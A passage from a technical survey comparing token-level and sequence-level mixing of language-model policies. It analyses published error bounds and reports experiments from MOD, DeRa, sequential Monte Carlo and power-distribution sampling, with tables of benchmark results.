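where V* is the best attainable value of the regularised objective and V is the value of the sequence-level mixture of the actual specialists.

The proof uses the assumption on C to show that the mixture's normalising constant, the sum of the geometric means over all responses, is at least e^(−C). Dividing by this constant therefore inflates an average by a factor of at most e^C. The average log-probability error is then at most e^C L, and so is the error in the logarithm of the normalising constant. The divergence of the mixture from the optimum is the sum of these two errors.

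The bound grows exponentially with C, from 5.4 L when C is 1 to about 44,000 L when C is 10. Shi and colleagues argue that C should be small because training penalises divergence from the reference policy and usually stops early. However, training penalises KL(π ‖ π_ref), while C limits KL(π_ref ‖ π). Suppose the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and the specialist gives one of them a probability of one in a million. The divergence that training penalises is then 0.69, but the one that C limits is 6.2.

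In fact, the assumption about C is unnecessary. For any response,

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{seq}}(y|x)}{\pi^*_w(y|x)} = \sum_i w_i \log \frac{\pi_i(y|x)}{p_i(y|x)} + \log \frac{Z^*(x)}{Z(x)} \le 2L$$

where Z and Z* are the sums of the geometric means for the actual and the optimal specialists. The weighted sum of errors is at most L. The last term is also at most L, because each geometric mean in Z* is at most e^L times its counterpart in Z. The divergence is therefore at most 2L, whatever C is. The published proof gets its exponential factor by replacing the geometric mean with the larger arithmetic mean inside a sum. Some terms of that sum can be negative, and then the replacement can make the sum smaller, so the step is not valid as written. The theorem's conclusion still follows from the shorter argument, apart from a question of units.

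The published bound omits a factor of β. The last line of Shi and colleagues' proof uses the objective divided by β, so it bounds the divergence. The loss in reward is β times the divergence, so the published bound should be 2βe^C L, and the shorter argument gives 2βL. Omitting β only loosens the bound when β is below 1, as it often is for language models, but the published inequality can fail when β is large. Suppose β is 20 and the optimal policy, here equal to the reference, gives two responses probability 0.5 each, while every specialist gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The loss is then 3.9, and the published bound is 2.3.

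Even the simpler bound is hard to use, because L is the worst error on any possible response, including responses that no one will ever sample. L also measures error over the whole response, so an error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 5 over 500 tokens.

More importantly, Theorem 4 says nothing about mixing token by token. In the original two-token example the specialists are optimal, so L is zero and the theorem correctly gives a loss of zero for the sequence-level mixture. The token-level mixture still falls 0.032 short. Since the inequality above holds for every response, it also holds on average over responses from the token-level mixture. With the split of the shortfall given earlier, this yields

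$$J(\pi^*_w) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{tok}}) \le \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{tok}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{seq}}) + 2\beta L$$

Theorem 4 does not bound the first term on the right. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they write that decoding a response-level distribution token by token may degrade performance. They expect energy-based methods, which score whole responses, to reduce the problem. They also note that their analysis treats a policy as a table of probabilities and ignores the errors a neural network makes in representing it.

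### A bound that includes later steps

Haarnoja and colleagues bound the loss from averaging the Q-functions of two tasks with equal weights. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Adding β log π_ref to the reward at each step turns their entropy bonus into the KL penalty and the policy they analyse into the token-level mixture. They measure disagreement between the two tasks' policies by the Rényi divergence of order ½, half of which is exactly −log z_t.

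Their proof has two stages. They first show that the averaged Q-function never underestimates the exact one, and that it overestimates it by at most the largest total disagreement that any continuation could produce. (The lemma omits a factor of ½ that appears in its proof; the version here follows the proof.) They then add up these possible overestimates along the responses that the mixture generates. For β = 1 and responses of finite length, the result is

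$$J(\pi^*_w) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{tok}}) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{tok}}}\Big[ \sum_{t} \max_{c} \sum_{s>t} (-\log z_s) \Big]$$

where c ranges over the continuations of the first t tokens. Disagreement about the first token does not count, so the bound is correctly zero for one-token responses. But a later disagreement counts again at every step that precedes it, and the maximum assumes the worst continuation each time. The next table compares the bound with the exact shortfall and with E[−S], the average accumulated disagreement. It assumes optimal specialists that agree on the first token in the two cases with openings.

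| Case | Exact shortfall | E[−S] | Bound of Haarnoja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-token example | 0.032 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| 1,000 tokens, log z = −0.01 at every step | 0 | 10 | about 5,000 |
| Two equally likely openings, then 1,000 tokens with log z = −0.01 after only one of them | 4.3 | 5 | about 2,500 |

When disagreement is constant, the bound grows with the square of the length, while E[−S] grows linearly. The bound also can't be computed for a real language model, because it takes a maximum over every possible continuation. Haarnoja and colleagues call their bound "likely quite loose" and conclude from it only that the loss shrinks as the policies become more alike.

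The experimental results were much better than the bound would suggest. In a simulation, one policy pushed a cylinder to a given horizontal position and another to a given vertical position. The averaged policy left the cylinder at mean distances of 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15 from three combined targets, compared with 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18 for policies trained directly on the combined reward. The spread was often as large as the mean, so these results show no clear difference. The tasks were also easy to combine, since neither policy had a target for the other's coordinate.

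### Replacing the bound with a correction

When the specialists are optimal, the correction of Hunt and colleagues makes a bound unnecessary. In text generation, their recursion for the factor a is

$$a(y_{\le t}) = \sum_v \prod_i \pi_i(v|x,y_{\le t})^{w_i}\; a(y_{\le t}, v)$$

with a = 1 for a finished response. The sum runs over the vocabulary. Replacing a on the right by its smallest value over the possible next tokens gives the lower bound of Haarnoja and colleagues. Keeping the actual values gives the exact correction.

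Hunt and colleagues also use the recursion for training. They train an additional network to predict the correction at one step from its own prediction at the next, and they vary the preference weight during training so that the network covers all weightings of a pair of policies. The training needs no rewards beyond those used for the specialists, so a version for language models could do without reward models, as MOD does. Hunt and colleagues also tried a simpler version that learns the correction only for equal weights and multiplies it by 4w(1 − w) for other weights. It did almost as well as the full version on every control task except one, in which a point moves in a plane.

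The baseline for direct training was a single network trained on the weighted reward for all weights at once. On the four-legged walker, this network did not learn a good policy, while the corrected combination almost always reached the right target. So a policy trained on the weighted reward can perform worse than a combination of specialists.

The theorem does not bound the loss when the network's predictions are wrong. For language models, the network would have to make predictions for a very large number of partial texts.

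Hunt and colleagues prove that a policy is at least as good as every specialist if it is built by giving each state-action pair the highest of the specialists' Q-values for the weighted reward. A token-level mixture has no such guarantee. When their grid world combined a task that rewards going left with one that rewards going right, the uncorrected average did not settle on either direction and performed poorly, while taking the highest value worked well. But computing those Q-values requires access to all the rewards during training. The guarantee is also relative to the specialists, and in the task with a shared corner, taking the highest value also missed the better compromise.

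### A bound for switching between language models

A more recent result for language models covers a related method. Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Collab*, let one of several models supply each token instead of mixing their probabilities. For every candidate token they estimate the target reward that the finished response would earn if a given model completed it, subtract a penalty for that model's divergence from the reference policy, and choose the token with the highest result. They bound the loss in expected target reward from the current text onwards by

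$$\min_j \left[\delta_j + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_j \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right] + \beta'\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here δ_j is the largest difference, over all completions, between the target reward and the reward model j was trained on. The first divergence is between next-token distributions, and the second is between the optimal and reference distributions over whole completions. The coefficients α and β′ set the strength of the two penalties.

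This bound depends on the mismatch δ between the target reward and the best single model's reward, and on two distances from the reference policy. It does not shrink to zero when every specialist is optimal, and it does not account for how the specialists disagree at later steps. For two rewards with weights w and 1 − w, δ is the smaller weight times the largest difference between the rewards. In the four-response example with equal weights, δ is 1, although no policy can lose more than 0.5 in weighted reward. The guarantee is therefore weakest when conflicting rewards are weighted about equally, which is also when the token-level error tends to be largest.

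## Direct measurements of token-level against sequence-level products

None of these bounds gives a useful number for a real language model, so the token-level error has to be measured. The cleanest experiments keep the component models fixed and compare token-level with sequence-level sampling from their product. Both samplers then have the same flaws from the components, so any difference between their outputs comes from mixing token by token. Most of these experiments combine one model under two prompts, or raise one model's probabilities to a power. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) tests specialists trained with reinforcement learning and estimates an error of 0.6 to 2.7 nats for 96-token responses.

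### Favourite physicists and favourite authors

Chan and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying a completion's probabilities under the two prompts should favour people who are both physicists and authors. They ran a beam search of width 20, guided by the token-level product, to find 200 completions that end in a full stop. They then scored each completion by the token-level product and by the product of its two whole-string probabilities.

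As a check, both sets of scores were compared with each completion's probability after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The string-level scores correlate strongly with that probability (0.958), while the token-level scores hardly correlate with it (0.090, p = 0.24). Compared with the string-level product, the token-level product gives too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan."

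A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose both prompts give "a" a probability of 0.2 and "Carl" a probability of 0.02. After "a", each prompt spreads its probability evenly over 100 endings, one of which is "great guy". After "Carl", each prompt gives "Sagan" 0.9 and spreads the rest thinly. The token-level product makes "a" 100 times as likely as "Carl". It then renormalises at the next step, which discards the fact that every ending after "a" is improbable under both prompts. As a result, "a great guy" and "Carl Sagan" are about equally likely. The string-level product scores them (0.2 × 0.01)² and (0.02 × 0.9)², which makes "Carl Sagan" 81 times as likely.

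The error in this calculation arises because Chan and colleagues multiply the probabilities without taking a root, so the exponents add up to 2, while MOD's weights add up to 1. Disagreement between the prompts plays no part, because here they agree completely. With weights of 0.5 each, both mixtures would make "Carl Sagan" 9 times as likely as "a great guy", and the error would be zero. The real prompts disagree about many names, so the GPT-2 test combines the effects of disagreement and the larger exponents, and it probably overstates the error that MOD would make with the same prompts.

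All 200 completions came from a search for strings with high token-level scores, and the resulting narrow range of scores weakens any correlation with them. The sample also omits strings that score highly under the string-level product but that the search missed. Chan and colleagues normalise the string-level scores over the 200 completions instead of over all strings. This rescales every score equally and leaves the correlation unchanged, but it prevents the test from estimating the divergence.

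### Raising one model's probabilities to a power

With only one model, the effect of the exponents can be seen on its own. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) study the power distribution, which raises a model's probability for each whole response to a power α above 1 and then normalises. Lowering the temperature to 1/α, the usual way to sharpen a model's output, instead raises each next-token probability to the power α and normalises at every step. Karan and Du call it a common misconception that the two are the same.

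The proof compares the weight each method gives a token. The power distribution sums the α-th powers of the probabilities of all responses that continue with that token. Low-temperature sampling sums the probabilities first and then raises the total to the power α. It therefore favours tokens with many mediocre continuations over tokens with one good continuation. In the earlier notation, z_t is now the sum of the α-th powers of the next-token probabilities, which is near 1 when one token has almost all the probability and small when the probability is spread over many tokens.

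Karan and Du illustrate this with three possible responses, "ab", "ba" and "bb", whose probabilities are in the ratio 0.40 to 0.25 to 0.25. With α = 2, the power distribution weights an opening "a" by 0.40² = 0.160 and an opening "b" by 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, so responses start with "a" 56% of the time. Low-temperature sampling weights "a" by 0.40² = 0.160 and "b" by (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.250, so responses start with "a" only 39% of the time. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.059 nats.

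Karan and Du sample from the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Their sampler adds a block of tokens to the response, then repeatedly picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It accepts or rejects each rewrite based on the ratio of the new and old versions' probabilities under the power distribution, corrected for how likely the sampler was to propose each version from the other. With enough rounds the samples follow the power distribution, but the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially with the response's length. Building the response in blocks is meant to reduce that number.

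Karan and Du report that this sampler nearly matches models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science questions, and sometimes beats them. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a less favourable test with α = 4, a 4-billion-parameter base model and problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Problems | Greedy decoding | Sampling at temperature 0.6 | Power distribution |
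|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With the power sampler, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. This is only a rough test of how token-level and sequence-level sampling differ, because the comparison used a temperature of 0.6, while α = 4 corresponds to 0.25. Ten rounds of rewriting per block may also be too few to reach the power distribution. Still, the results give reason to doubt that the sequence-level target is better for every purpose. Repetitive text can have a very high probability under a language model, and a sampler that follows whole-response probabilities more closely would then produce more of it.

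### Sampling from the product with many particles

An alternative to rewriting one response is to grow many at once. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a set of M partial responses, called particles, each with a weight. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, all particles start empty, and the program repeats three steps until every particle has ended:

1. It extends each unfinished particle by one token, drawn from the token-level mixture.
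2. It multiplies the particle's weight by z_t, the correction derived earlier.
3. It computes the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is M when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle holds all the weight. If this falls below a set fraction of M, the program draws M new particles from the old ones with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and gives them all the same weight.

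The third step, resampling, copies partial responses on which the components have agreed and drops the others. With one particle, the procedure is ordinary token-level sampling. As the number of particles M grows, the weighted particles converge to the sequence-level mixture. *Power-SMC* (2026) applies the same idea to the power distribution. It matches or exceeds the accuracy of the Metropolis–Hastings sampler in 13 of 16 model–benchmark combinations and runs 7 to 40 times faster.

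Chan and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters. They combined each model with itself under two prompts for the same task, with equal weights summing to one, as in MOD. They ran 100 examples per task with five random seeds and measured accuracy as the share of the total weight on correct answers. The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the better prompt alone and then of the product with ten particles.

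| Task | Llama | Qwen | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 → 41.2 | 13.6 → 15.8 | 26.2 → 28.5 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 → 41.9 | 54.5 → 56.2 | 36.4 → 35.7 |
| Producing JSON that fits a schema | 86.1 → 88.9 | 95.9 → 95.5 | 87.8 → 87.1 |
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 73.6 → 78.1 | 84.8 → 77.2 | 15.4 → 33.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 58.3 → 54.5 | 73.3 → 72.8 | 77.2 → 75.3 |

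These differences include both the benefit of combining two prompts and the benefit of sampling the combination more accurately. The two benefits can be distinguished for Phi on word sorting. The better prompt alone scores 26.2%, the token-level mixture also scores 26.2% (± 1.6), and using ten particles raises the score to 28.5% (± 1.1). Here the product beat the better prompt only when it was sampled with ten particles, though the token-level and ten-particle intervals overlap slightly.

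Chan and colleagues find that the product's accuracy tends to rise over the first few particles and stays level beyond ten. Among runs on the same example, those that better approximate the sequence-level product mostly have higher accuracy. The exception is MMLU, where neither the product nor a better approximation of it helps. This may be partly because MMLU answers are short, which leaves few later steps for the components to disagree on. Better sampling also does not help when the two prompts' probabilities are averaged arithmetically. The accuracy of such an average over whole responses is always the average of the two prompts' accuracies, however precisely one samples from it.

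Resampling had little effect. In runs that used the smaller of the two probabilities instead of their geometric mean, changing the resampling threshold or turning resampling off shifted accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighting complete responses, which any system can do after ordinary token-level sampling.

The extra computing time is moderate when the components share a tokenizer. On the JSON task, Llama alone took 0.33 seconds per response, token-level mixing took 1.93 seconds, and sampling with ten particles took 4.62 seconds. Accuracy on these tasks is not the reward that defines MOD's target, so a two-point gain in accuracy does not translate into a token-level error in nats.

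### Bounding the error from both sides

Measuring that error requires the normalising constant Z = E[exp S], with S again the sum of the log z_t, and token-level samples can miss the rare responses that dominate it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, address this by bounding log Z from above as well as from below. The idea is easiest to see with a single sample:

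$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{tok}}}[S] = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{tok}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{seq}}), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{seq}}}[S] = \log Z + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{seq}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{tok}})$$

S averages below log Z over token-level responses and above log Z over sequence-level responses. The two averages differ by the sum of the divergences in both directions.

More samples tighten both bounds. The lower bound uses the logarithm of the average weight of K token-level responses, where each response has weight exp S. The upper bound uses the same calculation with one of the K responses replaced by an exact sample from the sequence-level mixture. Averaged over repetitions, the first result is at most log Z and the second is at least log Z. Subtracting the average of S over token-level responses from each gives a lower and an upper bound on the token-level error.

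In the earlier example with rare responses, 1,000 token-level responses usually gave an estimate of zero, although the true error was 10.8 nats. An exact sample from the sequence-level mixture would almost certainly be one of the rare responses, and including it gives an upper value of 13.1 nats. The range from 0 to 13.1 is wide, but it shows that the lower figure can't be trusted.

Exact samples are hard to obtain. When the weights are positive and add up to one, exp S is never above 1, so rejection sampling works in principle. It draws a response from the token-level mixture and keeps it with probability exp S. The share of responses kept is Z, which is 80% in the two-token example, but in the example with rare responses it takes about 220 million attempts to keep one. Exact samples are therefore realistic only for short responses or for specialists that nearly agree.

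Zhao and colleagues also improve the sampler by training "twist functions" that predict, from a partial response, how much weight its completions will carry. The ideal twist function corresponds to the factor a in the exact next-token rule, and a sampler that used it would make no token-level error. Their experiments reweight a single model by a score for the whole response, such as its sentiment, and do not test products of several models.

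Chan and colleagues use the lower bound alone to indicate sampling quality and find that it levels off at about 10 to 25 particles. With one particle, the bound equals the average of S, so its rise from there to the plateau is a lower bound on the token-level error. However, the bound can level off below log Z, because additional particles can keep missing the same rare responses.

### Specialists trained on rewards

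The measurement closest to MOD's intended use comes from Hamidieh and colleagues. They trained 20 specialists from one 0.6-billion-parameter reference policy. Each reward is a simple text statistic, such as vocabulary diversity, formality or readability. For training, they used a KL penalty towards the reference policy and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt.

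They sampled 64 responses to each of 16 prompts from the token-level mixture for each of three weighted rewards, which combine two, four and eight of these statistics. They then weighted each response by the product of its z's to represent the sequence-level mixture. They did this for MOD's rule and for a stronger version that multiplies each specialist's log-probability ratio to the reference policy by a factor γ above 1. In the sequence-level mixture, this is equivalent to dividing β by γ.

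| Rewards combined | γ | Token-level error (nats) | Effective sample size | Reward, sequence-level minus token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 53% | +0.02 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 48% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 34% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.48 | 20% | +0.02 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.59 | 21% | −0.03 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 11% | −0.03 |

The error grows with the number of rewards and with γ. For MOD's rule (γ = 1), it is between 0.62 and 1.59 nats per response, or roughly 0.006 to 0.017 per token. If the error grew in proportion to length, a 500-token response would have an error of about 3 to 8 nats, but the earlier examples showed that it could grow more slowly or more quickly than that.

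The smaller estimates are probably sound, because Hamidieh and colleagues had 64 responses per prompt. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule of thumb, estimating an error of 1 nat takes about 3 responses per prompt, and estimating one of 2.7 nats takes about 15. But the effective sample size in the last row is only about 7 responses, so the true error there may well be higher than 2.72 nats.

The average reward hardly differs between the two mixtures. The differences are at most 0.03, on a scale where each separate reward has a standard deviation of 1. An exact formula helps to interpret this:

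$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{seq}}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{tok}}}[r] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{tok}}}(e^{S}, r)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{tok}}}[e^{S}]}$$

However large the error is, the reward stays the same if the specialists' agreement on a response is uncorrelated with its reward. This lack of correlation seems plausible for statistics such as formality, which depend on many small word choices. It is less certain for rewards that depend on one early decision, such as whether to refuse a harmful request. The specialists may agree on everything after a refusal and disagree on everything after an attempt to help, so agreement and reward would be strongly correlated.

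Hamidieh and colleagues also trained a policy directly on each weighted reward and measured its distance from the two mixtures. The sequence-level mixture is further from the retrained policy than the token-level mixture in all six settings, and the difference is significant in five. With eight rewards and γ = 1, the sequence-level mixture's divergence from the retrained policy is 61% of the reference policy's, compared with 45% for the token-level mixture. They conclude that normalising at every token is not what limits their predictions for these specialists.

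This result looks odd at first, because the sequence-level mixture is the one with the theoretical guarantee. But the guarantee concerns the exact optimum, and a policy after 28 steps of training need not be close to that. From the definitions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{retrained}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{seq}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{retrained}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{tok}}) = \log Z - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{retrained}}}[S]$$

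If the specialists disagree as much, on average, about the retrained policy's responses as about the token-level mixture's, the right side equals the token-level error. The sequence-level mixture is then further from the retrained policy than the token-level mixture is, by exactly that amount. The sequence-level mixture moves probability towards responses on which the specialists agree, and short training on the weighted reward apparently does this less. The token-level mixture may therefore predict the result of retraining better, even where it is further from the optimum.

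The error can also matter when the reward is unchanged. If the specialists were optimal, the whole shortfall would have to come from the penalty, so the token-level mixture would be about 0.6 to 1.6 nats further from the reference policy than necessary for its reward.

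## Single-reward tests against models retrained at other penalty strengths

A mixture is easier to compare with a retrained policy when there is only one reward. Liu and colleagues' decoding-time realignment (DeRa) mixes the reference policy with one specialist at weight λ to approximate the optimum for penalty strength β/λ. An experimenter can therefore obtain a retrained policy for every λ by using the same reward and training algorithm and changing only the penalty.

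This design also removes one source of error. The reference policy is exactly optimal for a reward of zero, so only the specialist can be imperfect. If the specialist's log-probability for a response is off by ε, the sequence-level mixture's log-probability is off by λε, apart from the normalising constant, so mixing at λ = 0.5 halves the specialist's errors and mixing at λ = 10 multiplies them by ten. The token-level error is zero at λ = 0, where the mixture is the reference, and at λ = 1, where it is the specialist. The retrained policy has its own training errors, so equal scores don't prove that the token-level error is small.

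### Why λ = 1 is a dividing line

At weights between 0 and 1, the mixture lies between two models that both write fluent text. Above 1, it extrapolates, exaggerating whatever the specialist learned. A small example suggests how the token-level error should behave. Both models give the first tokens g and s probability 0.5 each. After g, the reference gives x and y probability 0.5 each, while the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. After s, both models give x and y probability 0.5 each. The specialist is optimal for a reward of 0.59β for "g x", −1.61β for "g y" and zero for the other two responses.

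| λ | Probability of g, exact optimum | Probability of g, token-level mixture | Token-level error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.90 |

As the penalty weakens, the optimal policy becomes more likely to start with g, the first token of the best response. The token-level mixture does not, because the two models it combines assign the same probabilities to the first token. Its error stays below 0.002 nats for λ between 0 and 1, but at λ = 10 it earns half the optimal policy's reward. Good agreement at λ = 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of good agreement at λ = 5.

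### The language-model experiments

Liu and colleagues ran four experiments, each starting from a specialist with β = 0.1. Only the first two compare the mixture with retrained policies across a range of λ.

| Task | Model and training | Values of λ | Comparison with retrained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of a set length | T5-small, PPO | a range | yes |
| Summaries people prefer | T5-Large, policy gradient; repeated with DPO | 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5, 10 (policy gradient) | yes |
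| Rewriting arguments without inventing new ones | PaLM 2, reinforcement learning | 0.011 to 10 | no |
| Dialogue | Zephyr-7B, DPO | 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 | one retrained model, at λ = 0.5 |

T5 and PaLM 2 are Google language models, and Zephyr-7B is an open chat model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the single-reward method that MODPO extends.

In the length experiment, a summary earns a reward of 0 if it has between 40 and 50 tokens and −1 otherwise. The mixture and the retrained policies earned comparable rewards, which rose with λ, and produced summaries with similar length distributions. Liu and colleagues conclude that DeRa approximates retraining faithfully.

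For this reward, Liu and colleagues could also have compared both policies with the exact optimum, which multiplies the odds of an acceptable length by exp(λ/β) and otherwise keeps the reference policy's proportions. If 10% of the reference's summaries had an acceptable length, the optimum would reach 94% at λ = 0.5 and over 99.9% at λ = 1. This comparison would have exposed flaws that the mixture and the retrained policies share. As λ rose, both produced worse summaries, as judged by PaLM 2. Liu and colleagues point out that a model could earn this reward by copying the source text and cutting it off at the right length. The exact optimum would do this no more often than the reference does in its own summaries of that length. If the trained models did it more often, they shared a training flaw that comparing them with each other would not reveal.

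The second experiment, which is the most informative, used Reddit post summarisation, with a reward from a second T5-Large model trained on human preferences. For 1,000 test posts, PaLM 2 compared each policy's summaries with the reference and with the original specialist's, and the mixture's summaries with the retrained policy's. Liu and colleagues find that the win rates of the mixture and the retrained policies generally agree well, even for λ above 1. Both beat the original specialist when λ was above 1, so the mixture correctly indicated that β = 0.1 was too strong a penalty. In the DPO version, the mixture instead indicated that a stronger penalty would be better, and its performance again correlated with that of the retrained policies.

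The mixture does less well on a second measure. Liu and colleagues took pairs of summaries that people had already ranked and checked how often each policy gave the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. The mixture and the retrained policies score similarly when λ is small, but the gap grows with λ. In the appendix, Liu and colleagues describe this as expected, because the mixture is no longer a good approximation when λ is above 1.

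The two results are compatible. A win rate depends on the summaries a policy typically writes, and two policies can write equally good summaries while assigning quite different probabilities to a given text. Comparing those probabilities is more relevant to how closely the mixture matches the retrained policy as a distribution. Win rates are also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 comparisons.

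Liu and colleagues write that realigned and retrained models behave "very similarly". The evidence supports this for λ up to 1. Above 1, it supports similar quality as scored by a judge model, but not similar probabilities. Before presenting the results, they say they expect only a significant correlation in task performance. Such a correlation is enough for choosing a penalty strength, since the two performance curves can peak at the same λ even if their values differ.

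None of these comparisons reports the KL divergence from the reference policy, so equal win rates may hide a loss in the regularised objective.

Liu and colleagues still suggest using the mixture to search for a promising penalty strength and then retraining once at that strength, because the mixture requires running two models for every token. Averaging the two models' parameters would also avoid running a second model, but they found it performed worse.

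### Loss of coherence at large λ

In the other two experiments, strong extrapolation degraded the text. In the PaLM 2 test, the model had to turn a list of arguments for and against a proposal into prose without adding any. At λ = 0.011 it invented an argument, and at λ = 2 it kept to the list. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. When a user asked Zephyr-7B how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0 and a clear warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10 the warning ran words together and lost coherence, even though the sampler discarded unlikely tokens.

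There are three possible causes, and without retrained policies at these settings we can't tell them apart:

- The exact optimum for such a weak penalty may itself be poor text that exploits flaws in the reward.
- Token-level error grows beyond λ = 1, as in the example above.
- Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the specialist. Suppose training accidentally raises a nonsensical token's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 and leaves a sensible token at 0.5. At λ = 10 the nonsensical token's weight is 0.001 × 2¹⁰, or about 1.02, so it becomes twice as likely as the sensible one.

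The third cause would not affect a policy retrained at the weaker penalty in the same way, because each training run introduces its own errors and no later step multiplies them.

For Zephyr-7B, Liu and colleagues used the mixture to predict how a retrained model would perform. The mixture's scores on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4, stayed near their peak around λ = 0.5, so they expected a model retrained at β = 0.2 to lose little in conversation and to keep more of the reference policy's arithmetic skill than the original specialist had. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, against 7.37 for the specialist, and 30.0% on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, against 12.7% for the specialist and 36.5% for the reference. The prediction was right, but it tests the approximation only indirectly, because the mixture's sweep included λ = 0.4 and 0.6 but not 0.5.

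### A large gap on a newer model

No full repeat of the summarisation experiment on newer language models seems to have been published. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, which builds on DeRa and uses it as a baseline. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO at penalty strengths of 0.01 and 0.005. Mixing the 0.01 model with the reference model at λ = 2 should approximate the 0.005 model. They report results for both the mixture and the 0.005 model but do not compare them.

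| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5.4% | 8.3% | 7.43 |
| Specialist, β = 0.01 | 25.2% | 45.5% | 8.21 |
| Retrained, β = 0.005 | 26.9% | 46.7% | 8.45 |
| Token-level mixture, λ = 2 | 36.5% | 58.0% | 8.59 |

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a judge model to compare responses with those of a fixed competitor. Identical scores in two tables suggest that the specialist in the mixture is the one with β = 0.01. On AlpacaEval 2, the mixture gains 11 points over the specialist, while retraining gains less than 2.

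Token-level error is probably not the main reason. At half the penalty, the optimum's log-probability ratios to the reference are twice as large, apart from the normalising constant. The retrained model's scores hardly moved, which suggests that training stopped long before the new optimum. Its result also depended heavily on the learning rate. With the same β and a learning rate ten times higher, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 26.9% to 6.1%. The learning rate thus affected the score more than the choice between mixing and retraining did. Without KL measurements, these figures cannot show which policy is closer to the optimum.

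Extrapolating to λ = 2 raised Llama-3.1-8B's Arena-Hard score from 26.2% to 36.3% but lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 15.6% to 9.9%. The results table lists the same two AlpacaEval 2 scores for the mixtures of both smaller models, which is probably a copying error, so individual entries deserve some caution.

Zhu and colleagues also avoid running two models by training a single network to match the token-level mixture's next-token probabilities. This network inherits the token-level error because it isn't trained to match the sequence-level mixture. They tested it with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the reference and a version tuned for mathematics as the specialist. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 30.0% for the reference and 37.5% for the specialist. The new network reached 41.3% with moderate extrapolation (λ = 1.5) but only 29.6% with strong extrapolation (λ = 10), while its average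 answer shrank from 8,091 to 6,004 tokens.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a version of itself tuned to answer briefly. Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, the average answer on AIME 2024 fell from 8,718 tokens to 712, and accuracy fell from 42.9% to 11.3%. The change probably depends on an early choice between reasoning at length and answering directly, the kind of choice that token-level mixing handles worst. They trained no model for the intermediate settings, so it is unknown whether the exact optimum would switch as abruptly.

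### The same test on image models

The most detailed numerical repeat of this test uses image generators. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, drawing each step from a normal distribution. In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) take the weighted geometric mean of the reference's and the specialist's distributions at every step. As in text generation, this approximates a mixture over complete outputs. They trained the image model SDXL at six penalty strengths and used each version to imitate the others. The next table gives average PickScores for mixtures based on the specialist with β = 2,000. PickScores come from a model that predicts human preferences between images.

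| Target β | λ | Retrained | Mixture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 | −0.0003 |
| 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 | −0.0003 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 | +0.0001 |
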